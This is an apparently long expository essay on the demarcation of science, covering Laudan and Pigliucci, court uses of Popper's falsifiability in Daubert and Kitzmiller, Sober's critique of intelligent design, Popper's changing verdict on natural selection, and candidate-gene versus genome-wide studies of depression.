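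Laudan's description of Popper's criterion mixes the logical test with the rule of conduct. He describes cranks as willing to say what would refute them, but some of those he lists are not. His objection is stronger against the logical version, which also counts the stubborn cranks' claims as scientific.

His point about degrees is correct. Popper's method ranks the claim about all swans above the one about European swans because the first implies the second, but neither relativity nor astrology implies the other. Laudan adds that even if we could rank them, the more testable theory would not necessarily be more credible. Earlier philosophers called a claim scientific because it had stood up well to scrutiny. Popper asked only whether it *could* be scrutinised, so by his criterion a claim that fails a test has thereby shown that it is scientific.

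Good evidence is not peculiar to science. Laudan gives the example that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Carpenters have better evidence for this than cosmologists have for some of their assumptions. Not all sciences make steady progress, either. He suggests that there was little progress in acoustics between 1750 and 1780, or in human anatomy between 1900 and 1920.

These examples refute several simple criteria, but they do not show that every criterion will fail, and Laudan admits that he cannot prove it. He also accepts that people largely agree about the clear cases, which is some reason to think that the word "science" marks a real difference. He found the term "pseudo-science" hard to avoid himself, since he says that without a criterion we could still argue that a "piece of pseudo-science" lacks support.

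### Replies to Laudan

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher with a background in biology, accepts that nobody will find a short list of necessary and sufficient conditions for science. In *The Demarcation Problem*, he compares science to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Many games have a winner, but solitaire need not, and people understand the word "game" even though no single feature makes something a game. Pigliucci proposes grading fields by how much evidence supports them and how well developed their theories are. Evolutionary biology does well on both counts, string theory has well-developed theories but no new evidence, and creationism does badly on both.

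This is a good answer to Laudan's demand for strict conditions. But evidence and coherence are close to what Laudan wanted us to examine instead of asking what is scientific, so he and Pigliucci disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Pigliucci also has to explain why carpentry is not a science, even though its claims about joints are well supported.

He concedes that one can easily test whether the earth is a few thousand years old. In his view this does not make creationism a science, because creationists must either accept that the claim is false or retreat to one that nobody can test. They say that the methods of dating rocks are flawed, that the laws of physics have changed, or that God made the world look old to test our faith. The last answer is compatible with anything geologists could find, but the first two are not necessarily, since physicists can check dating methods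 against one another and look for signs that radioactive decay was once faster.

The history of geology makes it harder to separate creation science from science. In the journal *Zygon*, R. G. A. Dolby found that the usual criteria "do not force a clear decision" about creation science, partly because it resembles respectable eighteenth-century science. He accused its supporters of "pious fraud" for refusing to admit how tentative and out of date it was. Claims that were once worth investigating can become indefensible even if their content stays the same, as with Kepler's horoscopes.

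Supporters of creationism and of its successor, intelligent design, welcomed Laudan's conclusion. *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design*, from The Panda's Thumb, quotes Stephen Meyer, who argued in 1994 that if no demarcation criterion works, neither design nor common descent is automatically scientific or unscientific. But Laudan wanted the evidence to decide between the two, and he thought it overwhelmingly favoured evolution.

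### Popper at the Supreme Court

Popper's criterion next came up in court in a dispute over a drug. American judges decide which experts a jury may hear. Susan Haack's *Trials & tribulations* (2003) cites an estimate that by 1990 about 70 per cent of cases involved expert testimony, most of it scientific. Many judges followed a 1923 rule that admitted a scientific technique only if specialists generally accepted it.

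In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children blamed the children's birth defects on Bendectin, which their mothers had taken for nausea during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on animal and laboratory studies and on an unpublished reanalysis of the published data, and the lower courts refused to admit their testimony.

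The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the test for admitting scientific testimony. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that judges must make sure such testimony is reliable as well as relevant. He suggested they ask whether a theory or technique can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, and how widely specialists accept it. For the first question he cited both Popper and Carl Hempel, although Hempel had criticised falsifiability as a test of meaning.

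Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the old rule no longer applied but objected to this general advice. He was "at a loss to know what is meant" by saying that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability, and he suspected that some other federal judges would be too.

Rehnquist had reason to be puzzled, because researchers can test both "Bendectin causes birth defects" and "Bendectin does not cause birth defects" by comparing the children of women who took the drug with those of women who did not. A judge therefore cannot decide which expert to trust by asking whether a claim is testable. Blackmun's other phrase, whether the theory *has been* tested, is more useful if the judge also asks what the results were. But Popper is a strange authority for this purpose, because he denied that surviving tests makes a theory reliable or even probable.

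The courts have since made the question of what counts as science less important. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which concerned an expert on tyre failure, the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including that of engineers and others who rely on experience. The federal rule on experts, Rule 702, changed again in December 2023. The party that calls an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule does not mention falsifiability, and its test is close to the one Laudan preferred, which was whether a claim has good support.

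### Intelligent design at Dover

In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law much like Arkansas's, because the law's purpose was to promote a religious belief. Some opponents of evolution then turned to intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause produced certain features of living things. They usually did not say who the designer was. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, decided that biology students should hear a statement that described gaps in Darwin's theory and referred them to a book on intelligent design. Parents sued, and *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* came to trial in 2005.

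The board's lawyer asked the philosopher Robert Pennock, a witness for the parents, about Laudan's view that creationism is bad science. The Panda's Thumb reports that Pennock distinguished two hypotheses in his answer. Scientists have refuted the claim that the earth is ten thousand years old, if we rule out miracles. But nobody can refute it if we allow that a supernatural being may have made the earth look old, just as nobody can refute the claim that the world began five minutes ago, complete with our memories. Critics can therefore call one version of creationism false and the other unfalsifiable without contradicting themselves.

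Pennock's answer is more careful than Overton's, but it depends on which version of the young-earth claim creationists hold. Someone who says that the rocks *show* the earth to be young is making the ordinary claim, and Laudan's reply to that is right. Pennock's answer also depends on a rule against supernatural explanations, which philosophers call methodological naturalism. Laudan thought scientists had good reason to follow that rule because of its results, and would have to reconsider it if supernatural explanations ever produced results too.

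Judge John Jones ruled that intelligent design was not science for three reasons, each of which he considered enough. It allowed supernatural causes. It treated arguments against evolution as arguments for design, as if there were no other possibilities. And scientists had refuted its criticisms of evolution. Jones thus relied less on falsifiability than Overton had, though his last reason requires that at least the criticisms were testable. He also had strong evidence about purpose, because in drafts of the recommended book, "intelligent design" replaced "creation" and related words shortly after the *Edwards* decision.

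Pennock (2009), in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion*, defends such rulings against creationists who cite Laudan to argue that courts cannot distinguish science from religion. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a case about a football coach who prayed on the field, the Supreme Court abandoned the *Lemon* test in favour of one based on history. It did not overrule *Edwards*, but a judge could no longer simply repeat Overton's argument that the Act's main effect must be religious because creation science is not science.

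### What a designer would do

The philosopher Elliott Sober's objection to intelligent design is more precise than the charge that it is unfalsifiable. *Critical Notice*, Brigandt's review of Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), sets out the objection in terms of probability. P(O|H) is the probability of an observation O if a hypothesis H is true. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first.

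Defenders of design often argue that evolution would be extremely unlikely to produce something as complex as an eye. Even if this were true, it would not make evolution improbable, any more than an unlikely sequence of heads and tails shows that a coin is biased. They have to show that the eye is more probable under design than under evolution, which requires a value for P(eye|design), and Sober argues that they have no way to get one.

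The probability that a designer would produce a given feature depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. Human eyes, for example, have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. A blind spot is very unlikely if the designer wanted a perfect eye and could make one, but certain if the designer wanted exactly the eye we have and could make it. "An intelligent designer made the eye" gives us no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

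In 1802 William Paley compared living things to a watch found on a heath. The watch did not raise this problem, because he knew what watchmakers want and can do. Archaeologists identifying a stone tool and investigators identifying arson also draw on what they know about people. We would suspect intelligence behind a radio signal that listed the prime numbers even if we knew nothing about the sender. In doing so, we would assume that the sender could build a transmitter and had some reason to send a pattern rare in nature. These assumptions are modest, and we know from our own case that some intelligent beings satisfy them.

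Sober's argument also counts against the popular criticism that no competent designer would have given us an appendix or the panda its clumsy thumb. This criticism assumes that the designer would have wanted something better, but critics have no more evidence about the designer's wishes than defenders of design do.

Newton's theory needs auxiliary hypotheses too, but astronomers could check them separately, as Galle did when he looked for Neptune. Sober requires that assumptions about a designer also be checked separately. Inferring from the eye that the designer wanted eyes like ours, and then counting the eye as evidence for design, does not meet this requirement.

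Young-earth creationism is more testable than intelligent design because it takes specific claims from Genesis, including a date for creation and a flood. Supporters of intelligent design removed the religious details, which made their view look more acceptable to a court but, as Brigandt observes, also made it untestable.

### What the National Academy said

Scientific bodies have had trouble keeping these claims separate. Norton compares two publications of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1999 the Academy said that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested" and was not science. In 2005 a leading institute for intelligent design responded that its view was falsifiable. The institute had argued that the flagellum, the rotating tail that drives some bacteria, could not have evolved in steps because it does not work if any part is missing. Describing a realistic series of working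 intermediate forms would refute this argument. In a 2008 report the Academy described such a series for the eye and for the flagellum. Norton thinks the reply was effective, but that by giving it the Academy admitted that creation science was falsifiable.

The contradiction is partly one of wording. In 2008 the Academy answered the claim that the flagellum *could not* have evolved. Refuting that claim does not show that nobody designed the flagellum, since a designer could have made something that could also have evolved. By Sober's argument, the claim about the designer remains untestable. But this does not justify the 1999 statement, which was about creation science in general, including its claims about the age of the earth and the flood. Scientists had tested both long before.

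The 2008 report stated that any scientific explanation must be open to refutation, and it prominently presented *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with some features of land animals, as a successful prediction of evolutionary theory. Norton also objects that most of the evidence for evolution did not come from predictions. Biologists collect fossils, compare DNA and map where species live, and then work out what best explains the findings. He thinks the Academy should have asked creationists for evidence of supernatural intervention, without adopting a definition of science that fits its own best evidence so poorly.

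He may underrate *Tiktaalik*. Its discoverers searched rocks in Arctic Canada because they were the right age and type to contain an animal between fish and land vertebrates, and the search could have turned up nothing of the kind. However, neither one failed search nor one such fossil would be enough to refute or establish evolution. Norton is right that the case for evolution rests on how well a great many observations fit together.

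## Popper's verdict on Darwin's theory of natural selection

In a 1974 autobiographical essay, later published as the book *Unended Quest*, Popper wrote that Darwinism is "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research programme". Creationists such as Duane Gish could therefore cite him against evolution. If he was right, one of the central theories of biology fails his own criterion for science. In 1977 he told an audience in Cambridge that he had changed his mind, but philosophers still disagree about whether he had.

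Darwin made two claims that people often treat as one. The first, common descent, is that all living things descend from a few ancestors or perhaps from one. The second is that natural selection explains how they changed. Organisms vary, they pass on many of their differences to their offspring, and the variants that survive and reproduce best become more common.

Popper doubted only whether anyone could test the claim about natural selection. He said he was very ready to accept evolution as a fact, and Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, finds that he kept to this distinction in later writings. But Popper is partly to blame for the confusion between the two, because his 1974 essay defines "Darwinism" as a set of assumptions that begins with the evolutionary tree.

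### From a law to a near-tautology

Popper first discussed evolution in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws of development. The website Farnam Street quotes him calling the evolution of life on earth "a unique historical process". Since we can observe only one such process, we cannot test a law about the course evolution must take. This does not make natural selection untestable, and in 1957 Popper treated it like any other causal law at work within the process.

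According to Watkins's *Popper and Darwinism* (1995), Darwin became important in Popper's writings only when Popper was in his late fifties. By then Popper thought that knowledge grows much as species evolve, because scientists propose theories and eliminate the ones that fail. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he called Darwinism "almost tautological". A tautology is a statement that is true whatever happens. The philosopher David Hull objected that a theory is either a tautology or it isn't. Dolbeault thinks Popper meant that Darwinism is not a tautology, but that biologists are tempted to use it as one because they lack a good independent measure of adaptation.

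### Bacteria on Mars

In the 1974 essay, Popper thought that natural selection followed almost by logic from the situation it describes, which left little for observation to contradict. If a fairly stable environment contains things that copy themselves with small variations, some variants will suit the environment and survive, and others will not. He noted that something similar happens even without life, since stable atomic nuclei tend to become more common than unstable ones.

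Popper then asked what the theory predicts. It seems to imply that life on any planet will in time produce a rich variety of forms, given heredity and variation. Suppose we found life on Mars and it consisted of just three species of bacteria, similar to three on earth. Biologists would not give up natural selection. They would say that only these three forms were well enough adapted to survive, and they would say the same if there were one species or none. They could answer that variety evolves only under favourable conditions, but Popper doubted that anyone could describe those conditions in general terms except as the ones in which variety appears.

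The only prediction Popper could find in the theory was that evolution is gradual. Large mutations usually kill, so a large change has to build up from small ones. Even so, he thought biologists could not predict a particular change as astronomers predict an eclipse. He allowed one possible exception in brackets, for "certain changes in the gene population within one species". This was a bigger concession than it looks, because most experiments on natural selection are about changes of that kind.

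Natural selection seems to explain why organisms suit their surroundings. Popper complained that biologists define fitness as survival value and measure it by actual survival, so "the fittest survive" means only that the survivors survive. A species must then have been well adapted if it is still alive and badly adapted if it has died out.

Popper did not mean "metaphysical" as an insult. In the same essay he called the theory invaluable and could not see how biology would have grown as it had without it. When bacteria become resistant to penicillin, for example, the theory leads researchers to look for inherited differences between the bacteria and for a way the drug favours some of them. Dolbeault lists other programmes that Popper also called metaphysical, including the seventeenth-century idea that the world is a clock and the later idea that matter consists of fields.

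Popper meant the label as a warning. He thought theism had given people the false impression that they had an ultimate explanation of adaptation. To the extent that Darwinism gave the same impression, he considered it "not so very much better than the theistic view".

Popper called Darwinism untestable in some passages and only hard to test in others. He had said in 1963 that testability comes in degrees and that only theories nobody can test at all are metaphysical. By that rule, Darwinism is still science if it is only hard to test.

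### The peacock's tail

Popper gave the first Darwin Lecture in 1977 and published it the next year as "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind". In the extract in Critical Rationalism's *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution*, he considered common descent and the laws of heredity secure and well tested. He thought natural selection was harder to test severely than comparable theories in physics or chemistry, but that some tests existed and that we could watch selection happen in the darkening of moths in industrial areas.

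Popper counted himself "among the culprits" who had called the theory tautological. He said that several leading biologists who described it the same way had influenced him. C. H. Waddington had called natural selection a tautology with enormous explanatory power. Popper pointed out that a tautology explains nothing, so something had to be wrong with that description. He announced, "I have changed my mind about the testability and logical status of the theory", and called this a recantation.

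Popper's new argument begins with a bolder version of the theory, which says that every organ and every kind of behaviour evolved because it helped its owners to survive. This version is testable, and the peacock's tail falsifies it. The tail makes a peacock easier to see and catch. Darwin explained it by a further process, sexual selection, in which peahens prefer males with showy tails. Popper concluded that natural selection explains a great deal of evolution but not all of it.

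In a note in *Unended Quest*, Popper had already called the peacock's tail and the stag's antlers "falsifying instances" of the theory that fitness is survival value. He attached the note to the very sentence in which he says there is hardly any possibility of testing such a theory.

Dolbeault thinks the lecture leaves Darwinians with a dilemma, because their theory is nearly untestable if it includes sexual selection and testable but refuted if it doesn't. Popper's own rules suggest a way out, because they allow an auxiliary hypothesis that makes a theory more testable. If peahens choose males by their tails, a male with a trimmed tail should get fewer mates, which researchers can check by counting. Explaining every awkward organ by some unspecified preference would immunise the theory against refutation, but sexual selection doesn't require such explanations.

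### The letter and the last lecture

In 1980 *New Scientist* published Beverly Halstead's article "Popper: good philosophy, bad science?" In his reply, which appears in an anonymous compilation on the website Diffchecker, Popper denied that he had ever called palaeontology or the history of life unscientific. These subjects describe unique events, but researchers can often test the descriptions by deriving "testable predictions or retrodictions" from them. A retrodiction is a conclusion about the past, for example that rocks of a certain age will contain a certain kind of fossil.

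Popper wrote in this letter about the history of life, not about natural selection, and he did not say that he had changed his mind, though the compiler presents the letter as a further step in his retreat. The letter does answer a common complaint, made by the historian of science Stephen Brush (Brush, in *Popper and Evolution*), that Popper's criterion excludes historical geology and much of astronomy. It would exclude them if only forecasts of future events counted as tests, but a potential falsifier can report a past event.

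Popper gave his last major statement, the Medawar Lecture, at the Royal Society on 12 June 1986. *Karl Popper and the Two New Secrets of Life* (Niemann, 2014) printed it in English for the first time. By then he was mainly interested in what drives evolution. He thought that organisms partly create the selection that acts on them, an idea he traced to the psychologist James Baldwin. In the 1974 essay he had illustrated it with the woodpecker. Some birds first acquire a taste for a new food, selection then favours birds that are skilled at getting it, and selection for a better beak and tongue comes only later.

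In the lecture, Popper called the activity of organisms the only creative element in evolution and described natural selection as "no more than a highly suggestive and very useful metaphor". Dolbeault notes that Popper never claimed this addition would make Darwinism easier to test.

### Whether he changed his mind

Brush accepts the recantation, saying that Popper reversed himself in 1978 and declared Darwinian theory scientific. But the philosopher of science John Wilkins (1997), in *Evolution and Philosophy*, calls the recantation "rather weakly done" and adds that people who argue endlessly about the tautology charge rarely cite the recantation.

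Elgin and Sober (2017), in *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory*, argue that Popper was wrong to think he had changed his mind about the substance. They take his original claim to be that evolutionary theory contains no testable laws. On that reading, the lecture makes little difference. The bold version of natural selection is false, so it is not a law, and the modest version, that selection explains a great deal, is not a universal statement. Dolbeault agrees that the change is slight. He thinks Popper had mainly altered the definition of Darwinism by leaving out sexual selection.

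The sceptics are mostly right. Popper said in the lecture itself that he still believed natural selection worked as a research programme, and his 1986 remark about a useful metaphor would be odd if he had come to see natural selection as a well-tested theory. But by his own criterion a refuted theory is still scientific, so he had moved at least one version of natural selection from metaphysics into science.

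Darwin did not hold that version, since he had proposed sexual selection himself. The modest version has the same weakness as the claim that some protons decay. It gives no figure for how much selection explains, so a single exception cannot contradict it. Physicists dealt with this by testing a theory that did give a figure, and biologists can do the same if they can measure fitness without simply counting survivors.

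### Fitness and luck

Wilkins points out that Darwin considered organisms fit if one could *expect* them to survive because of their adaptations, whether or not they did. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty developed this idea in 1979, defining a type's fitness in a given environment as the average number of offspring its members would leave over many repetitions. The actual number can differ, just as a fair coin need not land heads exactly half the time.

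Suppose that an island has brown beetles and green beetles, and that each kind breeds true. A brown beetle has a 0.6 chance of surviving to breed and a green one a 0.5 chance, because birds see the green ones more easily. Every survivor leaves two offspring. The expected numbers of offspring are then

brown: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2,
green: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0,

so the brown beetles are fitter. Now start with ten of each, and let each beetle live or die independently of the others. The brown beetles will probably do better, but there is about one chance in four that more green ones survive, and one in six that the numbers are equal.

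If "fittest" meant "whichever survived", the green beetles would have been fitter in the years when more of them survived. If fitness means expected offspring, they were less fit but lucky. Such luck matters less in larger populations. With a hundred beetles of each colour, the chance that more green ones survive falls to about 7 per cent, and with a thousand of each it is about three in a million. "The fitter kind left more offspring" is therefore not a tautology, since it can be false and often is in small populations.

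A peacock's long tail can make him less likely to survive but still increase his expected number of offspring. Suppose that a long-tailed male has a 0.5 chance of surviving to breed and fathers four chicks if he does, while a short-tailed male has a 0.8 chance and fathers two. The long-tailed male's expected number of offspring is 2.0, and the short-tailed male's is 1.6. The long tail refutes the claim that every feature helps its owner to survive, but we would expect it if selection favours whatever increases the number of offspring. Biologists now make the second claim, since they count sexual selection as a kind of natural selection.

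Part of Popper's complaint still holds. In a large population, the kind with more expected offspring will almost certainly leave more, but this is a result of probability theory, and no observation of beetles could refute it. The philosopher Robert Brandon, whom Dolbeault quotes, called natural selection a "schematic law" that has no biological content until someone applies it to a case. Observation can refute the claims that colour runs in families on this island, that it affects survival there, and that the two chances are 0.6 and 0.5. Similarly, the proton searches tested the lifetime predicted by a theory, not the formula that used it to calculate the expected number of decays.

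To test such a claim, a biologist has to estimate the chances without using the result they are meant to predict. She might release marked beetles one summer, work out how well each colour survives, and predict the proportions for the following years. Ronald Brady argued in 1979 that this is much harder than it sounds, because fitness depends on an indefinite number of factors, and when a prediction fails a biologist can always suggest that some other factor interfered.

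This is Duhem's problem again, and the remedy is to check the suspected cause separately, as astronomers did for Uranus. This is harder in ecology, where weather, disease, parasites, food and predators all have to be considered, than in astronomy, where there are only a few masses and orbits. Hunt accepts the consequence in *Reconsidering the logical structure of the theory of natural selection*, arguing that natural selection can be stated without tautology, but that doing so reveals that biologists can predict accurately only in the simplest circumstances.

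### Moths and bacteria

The peppered moth, which came up at the Arkansas trial, is one of the simple cases. Its dark form spread when soot blackened the trees and became rare again after the air grew cleaner. The usual explanation is that birds eat whichever form, dark or pale, is easier to see against the bark.

The explanation can be tested in detail once someone specifies the size of the disadvantage. Suppose that in clean air a dark moth is 0.9 times as likely as a pale one to survive and breed. The ratio of dark moths to pale ones is then multiplied by 0.9 in every generation. (Moths carry two copies of each gene, which makes the full calculation more complicated, but the principle is the same.) The table shows the predicted change in a population that starts with 90 per cent dark moths. The last column is for a much smaller disadvantage.

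| Generations | Dark moths if the factor is 0.9 | Dark moths if the factor is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 88% |
| 40 | 12% | 86% |

If the dark form fell to 12 per cent in forty generations and birds caught the two forms almost equally often, predation could not explain the fall. The case against that explanation would be even stronger if birds caught more of the pale ones.

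Michael Majerus, a geneticist at Cambridge, measured how often birds ate each form of the moth. Critics had complained that earlier experimenters put their moths in places where wild moths seldom rest, so Majerus first studied where the moths settle on their own. He then released both forms over several years and recorded which ones disappeared. Birds ate a larger share of the dark moths. Colleagues who analysed his results after his death concluded that the difference was big enough to account for the decline of the dark form.

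Biologists explain the penicillin resistance in Popper's example by natural selection, but Dolbeault objects that they have not excluded other explanations. Contact with the drug might make some bacteria resistant, and they might pass the change on to their descendants. This would be inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea associated with Darwin's predecessor Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück had found a way to decide such questions in 1943, using bacteria and a virus that attacks them. They grew many separate cultures from a few cells each, then exposed them to the virus and counted the resistant bacteria. If exposure causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of acquiring it, so the counts should be similar. With an average of ten, for example, nearly all cultures should have between four and sixteen. If resistance comes from chance mutations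 while the cultures are growing, an early mutation will leave many resistant descendants, so most cultures should have few resistant bacteria or none, and a handful should have very large numbers. Luria and Delbrück found this second pattern.

The result could have favoured Lamarck, so it is the sort of test Dolbeault asks for. But it tested only one trait in one kind of bacterium, and Dolbeault's other reservation is fair, because experiments like these concern small changes within a species. They show that selection happens and how strong it can be, but not that it produced the eye or the wing.

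### A test of common descent

Biologists test claims about the distant past mainly by retrodiction, as Popper recommended in his letter. Common descent implies that living things belong to a single family tree. Biologists can estimate this tree from a protein that many species share by finding the branching pattern that requires the fewest changes in the protein. A second protein with an unrelated function should give the same or nearly the same tree, because the species have only one history.

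Requiring evolutionary trees built from different proteins to agree is demanding, because the number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of species. If we ignore where the tree begins, four species can be joined in only three ways, but ten can be joined in 2,027,025 ways. Two ten-species trees picked at random would match about once in two million tries. In 1982, partly in answer to Popper, David Penny and his colleagues compared trees from different proteins and found them far more alike than chance would make them.

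A believer in separate creation might reply that similar animals need similar proteins, so the trees would agree anyway. Biologists can answer this by comparing stretches of DNA where most changes don't affect how the organism works. The trees also don't agree perfectly. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, so different genes can have different histories, though biologists need separate evidence that such transfers took place. Within animals, however, widespread disagreement between the trees would have been a serious problem for common descent, so Popper was right to call it well tested.

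### What would refute natural selection

Several philosophers have tried to name observations that would contradict natural selection as a whole. Michael Ruse, later a witness in the Arkansas trial, replied to the Mars example in 1977 by adding the conditions Popper had left out: an old planet, different habitats fairly isolated from one another, and organisms that vary genetically. If biologists found that no new species had ever formed on such a planet, Ruse said, they would have to admit that part of their theory was false.

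David Hull pointed out in 1999 that Darwin himself had named findings that would refute his theory. Darwin wrote that it would "absolutely break down" if some complex organ could not have formed through many slight modifications. He also said that the theory could not survive the discovery of structures that exist only to look beautiful to people, or of a part of one species that had formed only for the good of another. Natural selection could not produce such a part, because the organisms that had it would gain nothing from it.

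Dolbeault makes two objections to these proposals and to Popper's own example of gradual change. First, they are too imprecise. Ruse does not say how isolated the habitats must be, how long is long enough, or how many species to expect. Second, they do not distinguish Darwin's theory from other theories of evolution. Henri Bergson, for example, thought that a vital impulse drives evolution but that living things still have to adapt to their circumstances, so he too would expect new species on Ruse's planet.

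The objection about rivals does not bear on whether natural selection is falsifiable, because an observation that contradicts both Darwin's theory and Bergson's is a potential falsifier of each. The overlap between the theories matters for corroboration, which requires risky predictions. Finding many species on a planet would do little to support Darwin against Bergson, though finding only one could still count against both.

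The objection about precision is much stronger, and it applies to Darwin's proposals in different degrees. "This organ could not possibly have formed in small steps" is not a basic statement in Popper's sense, because nobody can observe that no series of steps is possible. When defenders of intelligent design made this claim about the bacterial flagellum, biologists answered by describing a series. Darwin's example of a part that serves only another species is better, because researchers could test it. They could remove or disable the part in some individuals and compare their offspring with those of the others. If the part took substantial resources to grow and never benefited the individuals that had it, in any conditions where the species lives, it would be hard to argue that selection produced it. A biologist could still say that the part had once been useful, but would then need evidence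 for that claim about the past.

Exceptions cause trouble for many generalisations in biology. The biologist Robin Holliday complained in 1999 that Mendel's rules of inheritance have many known exceptions, and that no number of them would undermine the rules. Dolbeault answers that each exception does refute the rule as first stated, and that biologists then restate it for a narrower range of cases. This is logically correct, but Popper would have worried about it. A rule that allows any exception forbids nothing, and even a rule with an honest list of exceptions forbids less than it did before. The restated rule is an improvement only if it predicts where the next exceptions will be, as sexual selection does by predicting them in features that affect mating.

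### What creationists made of it

Brush reports that creationists used Popper's sentence from 1974 to argue that evolution was not a science and so deserved no priority over creationism in schools. In 1982, the year of Judge Overton's ruling in Arkansas, supporters of a similar law in Maryland wrote that "evolution-science like creation-science" could not be logically falsified. Brush writes that Popper had already reversed himself by then, but that "the damage had been done".

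Quoting Popper's recantation does not settle the matter either. An anonymous compiler on Diffchecker reproduces it along with the 1980 letter, but concludes that evolution and special creation are both historical sciences, and that one could equally well call both metaphysical research programmes.

Even in 1974, when he called natural selection metaphysical, Popper did not consider it equal to the theistic explanation of adaptation. Two metaphysical ideas can differ in merit, just as two falsifiable theories can. He thought that one could compare such ideas by the problems they raise and the research they lead to. Biologists had learned from natural selection how to investigate resistance to penicillin, and he wrote that no other theory so far had offered such guidance. He called the theistic explanation "worse than an open admission of failure".

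## The search for depression genes and the status of exploratory research

Biologists who studied penicillin resistance could use a theory to decide where to look, but much research begins without one. Astronomers map the sky, naturalists catalogue species, and geneticists read the DNA of thousands of people to see what they find. If a study must test a falsifiable hypothesis to be scientific, this work doesn't qualify.

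Twin studies suggest that inherited differences account for about 37 per cent of the variation in people's liability to depression. From the 1990s, geneticists tested particular genes they suspected of contributing to it, and later they began to scan the whole genome without a hypothesis about which genes mattered. The tests of suspected genes looked more like Popper's picture of science, but they turned out much worse than the genome scans.

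### Eighteen suspects

Early researchers could examine only a few places in the genome, so they picked "candidate genes", whose known functions suggested a link with depression. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The favourite candidate was therefore the gene for a protein that clears serotonin away after a signal. Early studies linked depression to a stretch of DNA beside this gene, which comes in a short and a long version.

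Other groups often failed to repeat the result. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who had the short version of the gene, which might explain why studies that ignored stress disagreed. Popper's rules allow this kind of change, because the new claim could fail a test of its own. By 2018 researchers had cited Caspi's paper more than 8,000 times. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, counted almost 200 tested genes across the field and found that few groups agreed with each other.

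In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most studied candidate genes on samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people, having published their analysis plan beforehand. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had examined the same variant. The team compared these 16 variants with eight measures of depression, making 128 comparisons. One passed their threshold for statistical significance, where chance alone would produce 0.4 on average, and its effect was tiny. They found no sign that stress or trauma made any of the variants matter, though the data were good enough to show that childhood trauma itself raised the odds of depression by about 66 per cent.

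Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues therefore simulated a study with half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma set at random. Even then, a sample as large as theirs would almost certainly have detected effects that a study of a thousand people had an even chance of finding. Border says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that efforts to find one gene or a handful that determine depression are "doomed to fail".

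The claim "this variant affects depression" has the same weakness as "some protons decay". It doesn't specify the size of the effect, so a study that finds no effect may just have been too small to detect one. The candidate-gene hypotheses were falsifiable when they predicted effects as large as earlier researchers had reported, and Border and colleagues refuted them in that form.

The problem was how researchers had tested these claims. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 found that the median study had 345 participants. Among new claims, 96 per cent were statistically significant, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to repeat earlier ones. Many failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have kept looking until they found a significant result. The idea has not disappeared. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers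 claims that single variants change how exercise affects depression, and considers it statistically unlikely that any one variant has a large, dependable effect of this kind.

### A million variants and no favourite

In a genome-wide association study of depression, geneticists examine millions of places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. At each place, they test whether one version is more common among people with depression than among people without it. Because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, these tests are equivalent to about a million independent ones.

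With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50,000 variants would pass by luck even if none had anything to do with depression. Geneticists therefore divide the threshold by the number of comparisons:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

If no variant matters, a scan that uses this figure has only about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one false positive.

Because the real effects are small, a scan needs an enormous sample to meet the strict threshold. In one earlier scan, the variant with the strongest evidence multiplied the odds of depression by 1.044, which would raise a lifetime risk of 15 per cent to about 15.6 per cent. Even with the ordinary 5 per cent threshold, a study would need about 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, a hundred times as many as the median study of genes and environments had.

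A strict threshold does not protect a scan against systematic errors. If depressed participants are more likely than the others to have ancestors from one region, every variant common in that region may look like a risk for depression. Geneticists try to correct for ancestry, and they check their findings in separate samples. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest findings from an earlier scan and tested them on British volunteers who had not been part of it, using the same threshold as for the candidate genes. Three passed. They had calculated that between two and seven should pass if all 16 were real, because even this sample was small for such weak effects. If none were real, an average of 0.05 would be expected to pass by chance.

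The largest genetic scan of depression so far is *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025). It combined data on 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without, from 29 countries. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome, including 293 not previously linked to depression. Gray (2026), in *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens*, describes a newer scan focused on depression that begins in adolescence or early adulthood. It compared 106,684 people with the condition to 451,042 without it and found 66 variants in 19 regions.

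The 2025 scan also tested whether its results could predict who had depression. It left out each of 42 groups of European ancestry in turn, used the remaining data to give every variant a weight, and added up the weights for each person in the omitted group. The odds of depression were nearly five times as high among the tenth of people with the highest scores as among the tenth with the lowest. But the scores explained only 5.8 per cent of the variation in liability to depression, and they did not predict depression in the largest sample of people with African ancestry.

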